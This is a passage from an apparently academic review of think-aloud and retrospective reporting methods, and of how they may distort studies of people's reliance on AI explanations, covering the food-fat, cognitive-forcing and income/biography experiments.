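Ericsson and Simon replied that people could not have answered such questions from memory. This defends concurrent reports, because these shoppers and students explained themselves afterwards. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on similar grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. Even so, a shopper who said "ooh, this one's softer" as she reached the last pair would have reported her thought faithfully but left out the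 effect of the pair's position.

### What people forget and add afterwards

Russo and colleagues measured how much people leave out when they report their thoughts after a task instead of during it. They had 24 students solve four kinds of problem, sometimes thinking aloud, sometimes in silence, and sometimes in silence with a report immediately afterwards. When students had only their answer as a reminder, they reported 25% fewer thoughts for mental addition than students who spoke while working, and 74% fewer for Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. These later reports left out 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the final ones.

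Other students saw the problem again while they reported. For addition, they made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 for thinking aloud. (Russo and colleagues describe this as a decrease in the text, but their table shows a 32% rise.) They suspect that students reconstructed part of the sum and reported the steps as memories. Some of the extra statements may be genuine, since a student who is adding and talking at once can easily leave a step out of the report.

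The same problem arises when a researcher shows the loan officer a chart again and asks what she thought when she first read it. The chart will help her remember, but she will also be reading it a second time, after making her decision. She may not be able to distinguish what she thought then from what she thinks now.

Eye-tracking studies are more encouraging. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024), a review of usability research, describes one that compared people's retrospective reports with a record of where they had looked. The screen elements they mentioned matched the ones they had looked at in 88% of cases, and only 3% were elements they had never looked at. Studies of concurrent reports also found a good match. However, eye tracking can confirm only where people looked, not how they interpreted what they saw. It would confirm that the officer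 who says "Debt, red, short. Not much debt, good" looked at the debt bar, but it would not show that she misread it.

### When the average effect is close to zero

The main evidence on reactivity is a meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011), *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They combined 94 studies that compared speaking with silent work. Plain thinking aloud had an average effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03), and the effect stayed close to zero when they allowed for whether the tasks were mainly visual. People who had to explain or describe what they were doing performed better than silent groups. All kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

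Hertzum and Holmegaard count 47 studies of plain thinking aloud in this meta-analysis, with 1,995 participants, and 27 studies of explaining, with 875. They write that having to explain accounted for 24% of the variation in performance. That would imply a correlation of nearly 0.5, surprisingly large for a pooled result. If the meta-analysis instead reported a correlation of 0.24, explaining would account for only about 6% of the variation.

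Thinking aloud can help on some tasks and hurt on others, so its average effect can be near zero even when it changes performance on individual tasks. In one task in Russo and colleagues' experiment, students chose which of two gambles was worth more on average, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. Comparing these takes two multiplications, which give about $2.21 and $2.32. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on this task by 20 percentage points, but lowered it by 14 points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no significant effect on accuracy for anagrams or Raven's matrices, or on average across the four tasks.

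Ericsson and Simon can explain the addition result, because they had warned that speaking may disrupt tasks in which people must hold partial results in memory. The gambles result is harder to explain with their theory. The students were working with numbers, which they could say without having to translate them into words, and nobody asked them for reasons, so thinking aloud should have been harmless. It should have been riskier for people solving Raven's matrices, who have to turn shapes into words, but thinking aloud did not reduce their accuracy.

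Russo and colleagues suggest that students multiplied more carefully when someone would hear if they took shortcuts. They call this speculation, but another of their results supports it. Students who solved the problems in silence, knowing they would have to report afterwards, mostly showed the same gains and losses as those who spoke while working. This suggests that some of the effect came from expecting an audience.

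Each accuracy figure is imprecise because it comes from only six students. The results still justify Russo and colleagues' main recommendation, that researchers should include a silent group instead of relying on theory to judge which tasks are safe.

Speaking also increased the time taken by 7% for both addition and the matrices, 22% for the gambles and 44% for the anagrams, though only the last two increases were statistically significant. The slowdown matters little if a researcher only wants to know how people read a chart, but it matters more if she wants to know whether they would bother to read it when busy.

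### A reflection test and a chart-reading test

Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, studied questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the answer is second. People who thought aloud gave about as many correct answers as people who worked in silence.

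The paper's two studies had 201 participants, but only the first included a silent group. The evidence on reactivity therefore comes from that study's 99 participants, 47 of whom thought aloud. With groups of this size, the researchers had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was larger than about half a standard deviation. They also asked everyone, after each question, whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. This may well have made both groups more careful on the next question and so hidden some of the effect of speaking.

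Psychologists usually take a correct answer on such tests as a sign of reflection and the tempting wrong answer as a sign that there was none. The spoken reports did offer a way to check this assumption, which scores alone could not. In the first study, about 20% of correct answers came without any spoken sign of reflection, and about 28% of tempting answers came with some. However, the raters could count only the reflection that people voiced.

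Most AI explanations look more like charts than riddles, and in the one direct test with charts, speaking aloud seems to have done harm. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, each relating three variables. One graph showed maize yield on the vertical axis and planting density (close together or far apart) on the horizontal axis, with line colour marking whether the soil had little or much nitrogen. A correct reading was that density made no difference when nitrogen was low, but that yield rose from two to seven with dense planting when nitrogen was high. Some students left out yield and said that nitrogen went up with density.

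Ali and Peebles divided the students into four groups of 15. One group thought aloud with the experimenter present and another did so alone. A third thought aloud and then summarised each graph, while the fourth studied each graph in silence and described it afterwards. The silent students interpreted the most graphs correctly, and their advantage over the ordinary think-aloud group was statistically significant. Neither the experimenter's presence nor the need to communicate a final interpretation seemed to explain the difference.

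This result is a warning for studies of explanations, because the students only had to report their thoughts and could see the graphs throughout. Ali and Peebles think that speaking and reading competed for the same mental resources. But their scoring may explain part of the gap. A trial counted as wrong if the student made a false statement and did not correct it later. People who talk throughout have more chances to do this than people who give a single considered description at the end. A silent reader may have briefly had the same wrong idea about nitrogen without saying it.

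Ali and Peebles call their demonstration definitive, but that is too strong for a study with groups of 15 and a result that runs against the average of the earlier studies. Their result does mean that some participants who misread a feature chart while thinking aloud might have read it correctly in silence. To rule this out, researchers could have a second group study the charts silently and then answer the same comprehension questions.

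### People and working conditions

Speaking may affect some people more than others. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud while solving Raven's matrices gained an average of 11 IQ points. Younger adults did not benefit, and neither group's performance changed on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The experimenters suspected that speaking had helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but a test of this idea did not support it.

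Double and Birney's own experiments show that asking people how confident they are can also change how well they perform. When older adults rated their confidence after each matrix problem, those who generally trusted their reasoning did better than similar people who gave no ratings, and those who didn't trust it did worse. If a study of AI explanations combines thinking aloud with confidence ratings, either may have changed the participants' decisions.

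The effect of speaking aloud on thinking can also depend on culture. *We Talk, Therefore We Think?* (Kim, 2002) found that talking while solving reasoning problems impaired the performance of Asian American students but not that of European American students. Culture may also affect what people say. *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols* (van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens, 2003) cites a study of usability feedback in which participants from individualistic cultures criticised more directly, and made more comments unrelated to the tasks, than participants from collectivistic ones. Doctors in two countries may therefore think equally well of the same AI system even if they make different numbers of critical remarks about it.

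Few laboratory studies include interruptions, which are common in hospitals and offices. In Hertzum and Holmegaard's experiment, 32 people tried to break four-digit codes while signals interrupted them with a small second task. Thinking aloud made people slower to deal with these interruptions, at 3.71 seconds compared with 3.38 for the silent group. It had no overall effect on how many codes they broke, but when the signal was purely visual, the speakers broke 63% of the codes and the silent group 39%. Hertzum and Holmegaard have no convincing explanation for this difference, and with 16 people in each group it may not replicate. A limit of 25 seconds per guess made the task harder for both groups equally.

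An earlier experiment by Hertzum and two colleagues is closer to how researchers run studies of AI explanations. It compared silent website users with users who thought aloud in either the classic way or the relaxed way, which includes voicing feelings and reflections. According to *Usability Testing*, an essay on the practice, relaxed speakers took longer, looked around, scrolled and moved between pages more, and found the work more demanding. Classic thinking aloud had little effect apart from slowing people down.

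### Speaking during or after a usability test

If speaking during a task (concurrent thinking aloud) can change it, researchers might prefer to let people work in silence and talk afterwards (retrospective thinking aloud). Hertzum combined 42 comparisons of the two procedures from 29 studies. On average, they revealed about the same number of usability problems. In the 16 comparisons that reported success rates, with 520 users, concurrent and retrospective participants were about equally successful. Because the retrospective participants worked in silence, this is also indirect evidence on whether speaking affects performance. The only clear difference was that tasks took longer when people spoke during them, by 0.43 of a standard deviation.

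Similar totals can hide differences in how the researchers found the problems. Van den Haak and colleagues had 40 students look things up in a university's online library catalogue. Half of them spoke as they worked, and the others commented afterwards on a video of their session. Hertzum's review gives these averages for the two groups:

| | Concurrent | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 37% | 47% |
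| Problems found per user | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Found only by watching the user | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Found only from what the user said | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Found from both | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Van den Haak and colleagues concluded that speaking had made the tasks harder. This would have caused more problems that observers could see and left people less able to comment on them. In Hertzum's analysis, however, the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Another study of a library website found the opposite pattern for speech, where 2.65 problems per user came up only in concurrent remarks and 1.00 only in retrospective ones. Together, these studies don't settle which procedure better reveals problems that observers can't see.

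This matters more for AI explanations than for library catalogues, because an observer can see someone click the wrong button but cannot see her mistake the length of a bar for the size of a debt. The usability studies show that the two procedures reveal similar numbers of problems in total, but not that either would reveal most misreadings of this kind.

Retrospective participants also seem to give more explanations and suggestions. In one study, 44% of their remarks explained something or described a difficulty, compared with 14% for people who spoke while working. Two other studies found almost no difference, so the average difference is very uncertain. Retrospective sessions can also take longer. In a test of a healthcare system, participants needed 87 minutes instead of 50. Researchers testing an email program with frail elderly users had to stop three of the five retrospective sessions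 because participants found it stressful to see their own mistakes.

### What to expect when someone judges an AI explanation

None of these experiments involved an AI system, so they support only cautious predictions. Researchers who study explanations often ask participants for their reasons, and the reassuring average result for plain thinking aloud doesn't apply to those sessions. Participants will probably spend longer on an explanation and look at more of it than they would at work, as the website users did when they voiced their reflections.

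It is hard to predict whether thinking aloud will make participants follow the AI more or less. Having to give a reason may work like cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. In that case, participants would show less overreliance in the study than in daily use. But Hertzum and Holmegaard cite research suggesting that people who must give reasons look for the option they can best justify instead of the best option. An explanation supplies reasons for the AI's answer. A loan officer who feels vaguely uneasy about an applicant the AI recommends approving may have no reason of her own to give, so she might accept the recommendation if she has to justify her decision, even if she would otherwise have overruled it.

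Speaking could also change how well people decide. Explaining usually improves performance, but Hertzum and Holmegaard also mention a simulated forest fire in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who worked in silence, possibly because the fire kept spreading while they talked. A doctor with a full waiting room may be under similar time pressure, so results from a study that gives her unlimited time may not hold in her clinic.

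People are likely to give reasons that seem respectable. Asked afterwards why she approved the loan, the officer will probably mention income, even if the green bars did more to persuade her. Her unprompted "But it's green" is better evidence of what persuaded her, because she said it just as she stopped doubting. But she may never mention the AI's 81% if it made the whole application look sound before she had read any of it.

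Reactivity causes the most trouble when researchers compare groups. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of how physicians reach a diagnosis, one group thought aloud on the telephone while a control group only entered ratings online. The paper lists as a limitation that speaking could have affected the ratings, and so the difference between the groups.

Asking everyone to speak does not solve this problem when the groups see different explanations, because speaking could favour one explanation over another, just as it helped with the gambles and hurt with the addition. Talking may make a chart harder to use if people must keep several bars in mind, but it may help them use a set of similar cases by slowing their reading. In a study where people judged the fat content of food, thinking aloud may even have reversed which kind of explanation they preferred. Researchers can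 check for such a reversal by having other participants judge the same cases in silence, although this roughly doubles the number of people they need.

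## Judging fat in food: when thinking aloud may have reversed the result

The suspicion that thinking aloud can change which explanation people prefer comes from one early set of studies, reported by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They mainly wanted to know whether researchers can judge an explanation by asking people to predict an AI's answers, or by asking how much they like and trust it. They added a small think-aloud study to find out why participants preferred one explanation over the other, but the people thinking aloud had the opposite preference.

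### The task and the two explanations

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. An AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers put its six errors at the same points in the sequence for everyone.

Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and another kind for the rest. The first kind showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call these example-based explanations inductive, because people have to work out from the examples what makes a plate fatty. They call the second kind, which listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, deductive, because people apply general knowledge (nuts are fatty) to the plate.

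The AI's errors came from misrecognising food. For example, it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the churros with the four photographs of fries could see the mistake. In another case, the list named avocado and bacon, but the plate held apples and beets.

### Three studies with different answers

In the first online study, people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide (forward simulation). In the second, they made their own decisions with the AI's help. The think-aloud study repeated the second task in a laboratory and ended with an interview.

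| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding for oneself | Deciding while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 183 | 102, of whom 65 saw explanations | 11 |
| Preferred similar plates | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 |
| Trusted similar plates more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 |
| Accuracy on the AI's errors, similar plates | 0.40 | 0.63 | not reported |
| Accuracy on the AI's errors, ingredient list | 0.41 | 0.48 | not reported |

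Accuracy in the first column means predicting the AI correctly, so only the two columns on deciding measure the same skill. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but they did not repeat the think-aloud study.

The results in the middle column are a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations by questionnaire. Most people preferred and trusted the ingredient list, but it left them worse at catching the AI's errors than the similar plates did. The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. By that measure, overreliance was 37% with similar plates and 52% with ingredients.

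Similar cases do not always protect people in this way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations made people more willing than feature-based ones did to take correct advice, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. The advantage of the similar plates may depend on how easily people notice a mismatch between photographs.

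### What people said about the plates and the lists

The transcripts suggest that people worked in a different order depending on which explanation they saw. When shown similar plates, one participant often judged the meal first and then used the AI to confirm the judgement. This person said a cake probably had more than 30% fat "because it's cake, and that's cream cheese", and only then noted that the AI agreed. Another participant, who saw the ingredient list for the same cake, started with what the AI had recognised, found it sensible and agreed. If online participants who saw similar plates also judged the meal first, they would have had their own opinion to compare with a wrong recommendation, which might explain why they caught more errors.

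People also had different reasons for trusting the AI. Some took the four photographs as evidence that it "had data backing it up". One participant reasoned that an AI able to recognise steak must know more than they did about the fat in steak. Checking the ingredients was a good way to catch this AI's errors, but a real system could recognise steak without knowing its fat content, so the same reasoning could mislead people.

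Participants forgave errors that seemed reasonable for an AI to make, but lost more trust when an error didn't fit with the others. One person had concluded that the AI went by shape and colour, then saw it fail on a dessert after it had recognised other desserts, and could no longer tell what it was doing. A trust rating would have recorded the drop in trust, but not that the error had contradicted this person's theory of how the AI worked.

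Many participants said that the similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had the plates. Sometimes they hadn't noticed that the meal differed from the four examples, or had noticed but thought it close enough. The plates had the opposite effect in the online study. Buçinca and colleagues give no counts, so we can't tell how large the reversal was or whether just two or three people produced it.

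### Was thinking aloud a form of cognitive forcing?

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the think-aloud instruction acted as cognitive forcing. They argue that people who have to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, so they favour the kind that is easier to study. Of those people, 61% said the ingredient lists took more thought. People who make their own decision can skip the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many of them found the lists too demanding to check, took them as a sign of a competent AI and followed its advice. Participants who think aloud have to talk about the explanation, so they have to study it, as people predicting the AI's answer do.

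Participants' reports of difficulty fit this account. Ten of the 11 speakers found the similar plates easier to understand, while the 65 online participants rated the two kinds about equally. Later, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) warns that people who are not thinking aloud may engage less with AI explanations, especially when little is at stake, and that some of its own findings might disappear in that setting.

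With 11 people, chance is the first thing to rule out. Suppose that 37% of people truly prefer similar plates when they make their own decisions. The probability that eight or more of 11 would do so is then

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.37^k × 0.63^(11−k), for k = 8 to 11, ≈ 0.018

or about one in 56. But the 37% is itself an estimate from 65 people. Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both groups, compares 8 of 11 with 24 of 65 and gives a probability of about 0.03, or 0.045 if a difference in either direction counts. The gap in trust is harder to put down to luck. Comparing 9 of 11 with 23 of 65 in the same way gives about 0.007 for a difference in either direction, although these are the same 11 people and not a second piece of evidence.

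So the two groups probably did differ. The calculation can't show why, because speaking was only one of several differences between them and there was no silent group in the laboratory. The online participants were American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and took about ten minutes on average to judge all 24 meals and complete the questionnaires. The speakers were mostly graduate students aged 23 to 29. Some of them studied design and may simply like pictures. The speakers also discussed with a researcher how each AI worked and why they trusted it. This happened too late to affect their decisions about the food, but it could have affected the preferences they reported.

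The result also fits poorly with the forcing account, because cognitive forcing is supposed to help people reject wrong advice, and the speakers apparently accepted more of it with the explanation they found easiest to follow. They may have thought harder about the photographs and talked themselves into seeing a resemblance. That would still be an effect of speaking, but not the one Buçinca and colleagues propose.

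Thinking aloud doesn't always draw people to the explanation either. *Show me the evidence* began with three think-aloud sessions in which people judged claims true or false. The participants mostly read the source documents and ignored the AI's verdicts and explanations, since they could decide without them. The researchers then changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim. In two further sessions, people paid more attention to the AI. Five people can't establish much, but they do show that someone can think aloud while mostly ignoring the explanation. Participants in the food study had little to talk about besides the meal and the AI's output.

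### Forcing people to think on purpose

If thinking aloud works like cognitive forcing, its effects should resemble those of designs built for that purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI again had an accuracy of 75%. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a note when it was uncertain. The forcing designs delayed the advice in one of these ways:

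- People had to click a button to see it.
- They made a first decision alone and could then change it.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrates, people followed it in 64% of choices in the ordinary designs and 48% in the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary designs and 27% in the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, which suggests that making people pause may help about as much as making them reach a full decision.

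Over all the meals, however, forcing did not make people more accurate. They found the main source of carbohydrates 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports the same trade-off for people who compared pairs of faces. Delaying the advice or showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. If speaking has the same effect, users in a think-aloud study will seem less gullible than they are at work, but also less willing to take good advice.

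Forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire. In the half of the sample with higher scores, forcing reduced agreement with the AI's errors from 77% to 57%. The drop in the other half, from 50% to 37%, could be due to chance. Graduate students who volunteer to talk through 24 meals may well belong to the first group, in which case thinking aloud would affect them more than most users.

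Even deciding first doesn't always help. In an experiment from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people made a decision and then read why the AI's answer was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. Explanations that addressed people's own answers seem to have been persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

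Forcing can also be done with a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

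The group asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than the what-if group, but no forcing design differed significantly from having no question. These results don't fully support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The assumptions group was also the most accurate in the raw figures but the least accurate in a statistical model that allowed for individual differences and tasks.

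Their separate think-aloud sessions with 12 people are more direct evidence on whether speaking forces engagement. Before any forcing question appeared, five people concentrated on the draft, three used the plan as a reference when needed, and only four began with the plan. The forcing questions then sent people back to steps they had not examined and source material they had passed over. Everyone had been thinking aloud from the start, so speaking was evidently not enough to make them read the plan carefully. However, each person reviewed the same two tasks under all three conditions, so some of the rechecking may have come from repetition.

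### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to compare thinking aloud with working in silence among people using AI advice. The closest is a test of written-style reflection, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), in which 228 students answered reasoning questions, consulted ChatGPT and answered again. Half of them first had to respond to three prompts, including "What would make me reject the ChatGPT recommendation?" That half accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for the others, and spent about 18 seconds longer on each question.

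These prompts ask for reasons, so the result would apply more to sessions where a moderator asks "why" than to plain thinking aloud. The size of the effect is also doubtful until someone resolves an inconsistency in the paper's figures. Students without the prompts gave the same final answer as ChatGPT on 59% of questions. Given how often ChatGPT was right and how often they accepted its errors, no more than about 51% of their final answers could have been correct, yet Ren reports 72.4%.

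There is also weaker, correlational evidence for the same effect. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who more often put their reasoning into typed messages to an AI did better when they later worked without it. The correlation stayed between 0.29 and 0.35 after controlling for how much they wrote. But careful thinkers may explain themselves more and also learn more, even if explaining doesn't help.

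To settle the matter for the food task, researchers would recruit everyone from one pool and randomly assign them to think aloud or stay silent. Both groups would judge the same meals with both kinds of explanation, and would need to work in the same conditions. In the reflection test by Byrd and colleagues, for example, silent participants also stayed at a table with a researcher until they finished. A third group working silently and alone would show how much the researcher's presence matters. A fourth group would work silently but decide before seeing the advice, which is a known forcing design. Comparing this group with the think-aloud group would show whether speaking has similar effects.

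All the groups should fill in the same questionnaire on preference and trust before anyone interviews them. The researchers would count separately how often people followed wrong and right advice, since forcing seems to reduce both. Eye tracking would show how long people looked at each explanation. Nobody measured this in 2020, although the forcing account depends on it. The AI should make more errors, because three per kind of explanation are too few to estimate a person's overreliance well.

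The number of people needed depends on how much speaking aloud changes their preferences. If it moved the share who prefer similar plates from 37% to 62%, about 62 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a shift half that size, each group would need about 245. Recording people online makes groups this large possible. In the Game of 24 study by Wurgaft and colleagues, a program checked every 20 seconds whether people were speaking enough and reminded them if not.

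Their study also had a silent group, though with only 60 people. The silent players solved 53% of the problems and the speakers solved 49% of the same ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The speakers also took about seven seconds longer. Both groups found mostly the same problems easy or hard. A study of AI advice should likewise compare silent and speaking participants for each kind of explanation.

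Wurgaft and colleagues dropped speakers whose recordings contained too little relevant speech, but a silent group can't be filtered this way. If people who say little also tend to follow the AI, dropping them would make speaking appear to reduce overreliance. The main comparison in a study comparing speakers with a silent group should therefore include all participants in their assigned groups, even those who hardly spoke.

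## Income and biographies: how people decide to overrule an AI

In the food study, people could spot a wrong recommendation when the photographs did not match the meal. Tables and text rarely give such a visible clue, so people need other reasons to overrule an AI. Valerie Chen and three colleagues studied those reasons in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They had 26 people decide every case alone and then again with an AI. This let them find the decisions in which someone gave up a right answer or corrected a wrong one, and check what that person had said at the time.

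### Sixteen cases, decided twice

Half of the participants used nine facts, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, to judge whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a short online biography and chose whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. For both tasks the AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

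After five practice cases with feedback, participants decided 16 cases without the AI and without having to think aloud. They then saw the same 16 cases in a new order, with the AI's answer and an explanation, and this time they thought aloud. Eight cases came with feature weights from LIME, which appeared as bars for income and as coloured words in the biographies. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each shown with the AI's answer and the true answer. About half the participants started with the feature weights and the rest with the similar cases. Many didn't notice that they had seen the cases before.

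The AI was right on ten of the 16 cases, or 62.5%. Its usual accuracy was higher, at 80.8% for income and 75.4% for biographies, but the researchers included many of its errors so they could watch people deal with them.

### Coding decisions before knowing the outcome

Two researchers developed the codes together on four participants' transcripts, using open coding from grounded theory, and then divided up the rest. They gave each decision one row in a spreadsheet and coded what happened while the participant was making it, without knowing whether the decision was correct. After coding every row, they added columns showing whether the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. They could then compare, for example, what people said when they wrongly accepted the AI's answer with what they said when they rightly rejected it.

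Coding without knowing whether the AI was right matters most for ambiguous remarks. One participant spent a long time on a chart of feature weights, said "Doesn't seem unbelievable to me" and followed the AI. A coder who knew the AI was wrong might have labelled this uncritical acceptance.

However, the coders inevitably knew which explanation a participant was discussing, so any expectation that one kind would work better could still have influenced them. Chen and colleagues also report no measure of agreement between coders, and after the first four participants, only one person coded each transcript.

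### Three kinds of intuition

Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision. They distinguish intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI's limits, and each type could lead participants to overrule the AI.

People who had a strong intuition about the outcome could go with their own answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and said, "So I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." When a strong view matched the AI's answer, people sometimes decided without looking at the explanation. People with only a weak view looked to the explanation for help, and tended to accept the AI's answer if they found nothing wrong with the explanation.

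People used their intuition about the features to argue with the explanation. One participant complained that "the weight for occupation is not high enough". Others used information the chart did not show, such as career stage, which they inferred from age, education and occupation. Reading one biography, a participant noticed that the model had picked up "university" but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not really a professor. People used the same kind of knowledge to judge how close the similar cases really were and what a difference in age or working hours would mean. Sometimes the explanation changed their minds instead. One person saw medical words highlighted in support of "professor", realised that there are professors of medicine, and accepted the answer.

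The third route to overruling the AI was to recognise that a particular prediction might be unreliable. Some participants distrusted a prediction that gave weight to a person's sex, or thought that an AI would struggle with an unusually written biography. These general doubts came mainly from people who knew machine learning. The similar cases gave participants a simpler reason for doubt, because they showed when the AI had got those cases wrong. One participant noticed that the AI's predictions for both similar cases were "completely off from the actual income".

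All three routes can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In 95 decisions where the explanation showed feature weights, both the participant's first answer and the AI's were right, but six final answers were wrong, mainly because people objected to some detail, such as the exact weight of a feature. This did not happen in any of the 88 such decisions where the explanation showed similar cases.

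### Accuracy with and without the AI

The first two rows of this table give the overall accuracies that Chen and colleagues report. The other rows follow from their counts of individual decisions.

| | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
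| Biographies, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

People shown similar cases were more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time. Researchers call this complementary performance, and studies of AI advice seldom find it. When the AI was right, people were more accurate with either kind of explanation than they had been alone. When it was wrong, people shown similar cases did about as well as they had alone, while people shown feature weights did much worse.

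Overall, participants made more correct decisions with similar cases than with feature weights, but the difference was less than one decision per person in each task. They got 74 right in each task with similar cases, compared with 63 for income and 67 for biographies with feature weights. Each figure is out of 104 decisions by 13 people.

### People who were right and then followed the AI

With feature weights, there were 31 decisions in which the participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In 18 of them the participant ended up with a wrong answer. The transcripts show that people did this for different reasons:

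- Eight times, people said that their own view was weak and deferred to the AI.
- Six times, they found the explanation convincing. In the income task, they had considered only some of the features.
- Four times, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

A score would show only 18 lost answers. The remarks suggest that a clearer chart might help people who overlooked some features, but probably not those who already thought the explanation was poor.

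Chen and colleagues conclude that feature weights disrupt people's natural intuition. Some remarks support this, especially for biographies, where the explanation coloured words in the text itself. One participant said that the highlights made them "think less", and another found themselves scanning the colours instead of reading. The similar cases were separate from the case being judged, so people could form a view before looking at them.

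The counts fit this account better for biographies than for income. In the biography task, people lost 10 of 17 right answers when they saw feature weights and 5 of 20 when they saw similar cases. In the income task, the difference was small: they lost 8 of 14 with feature weights and 9 of 18 with similar cases. "Losing" a right answer may also be too strong a term. Nobody recorded what people were thinking when they decided alone, and guessing between two options is right half the time. The people who said their view was weak may have had little intuition to disrupt.

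### When the AI was wrong on both examples

In the income task, seeing similar cases helped mainly when the participant's first answer and the AI's were both wrong. Participants then rejected both answers and reached the right one in 6 of 21 decisions with similar cases, compared with 1 of 25 with feature weights.

Seeing that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases was the strongest prompt for overruling it. Across the two tasks, participants saw two such errors in 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. They answered 20 of those 23 correctly. In the transcripts, most people who had disagreed with the AI from the start were eager to discredit it once they noticed the two errors. They became more confident in their own view and suggested what the AI had missed. When it had been wrong about only one of the two cases, they compared the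 cases more carefully but often still followed it.

Almost all of the advantage of similar cases over feature weights comes from those 23 decisions. In the other 55 decisions where the AI was wrong, participants shown similar cases were right 14 times, or 25%, compared with 21% for feature weights. The 23 decisions were also somewhat easier, since participants had got 15 of them right alone, compared with 23 of the other 55. But with the AI's help, their score rose to 20 on the 23 decisions and fell to 14 on the other 55.

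On the income task, someone who followed the AI unless it was wrong about both similar cases would have scored 75%, compared with the participants' 71.1%. The benefit may therefore have come less from seeing how the AI reasons than from learning how often it had been right on similar cases.

The feature charts also contained a warning sign when the weights for and against a prediction nearly cancelled out, because the model then had no strong grounds for either answer. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the charts for 41 of the AI's 78 errors but only 23 of its 130 right answers. Few participants remarked on it. An explicit label might have helped them, but if the AI made fewer errors, a larger share of these warnings would be false alarms.

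Participants did not recognise how much the similar cases had helped. In the interviews, 11 preferred feature weights, 10 preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature weights had done better with similar cases. Like the ratings in the food study, these preferences are a poor guide to which explanation leads to better decisions.

### What the design can support

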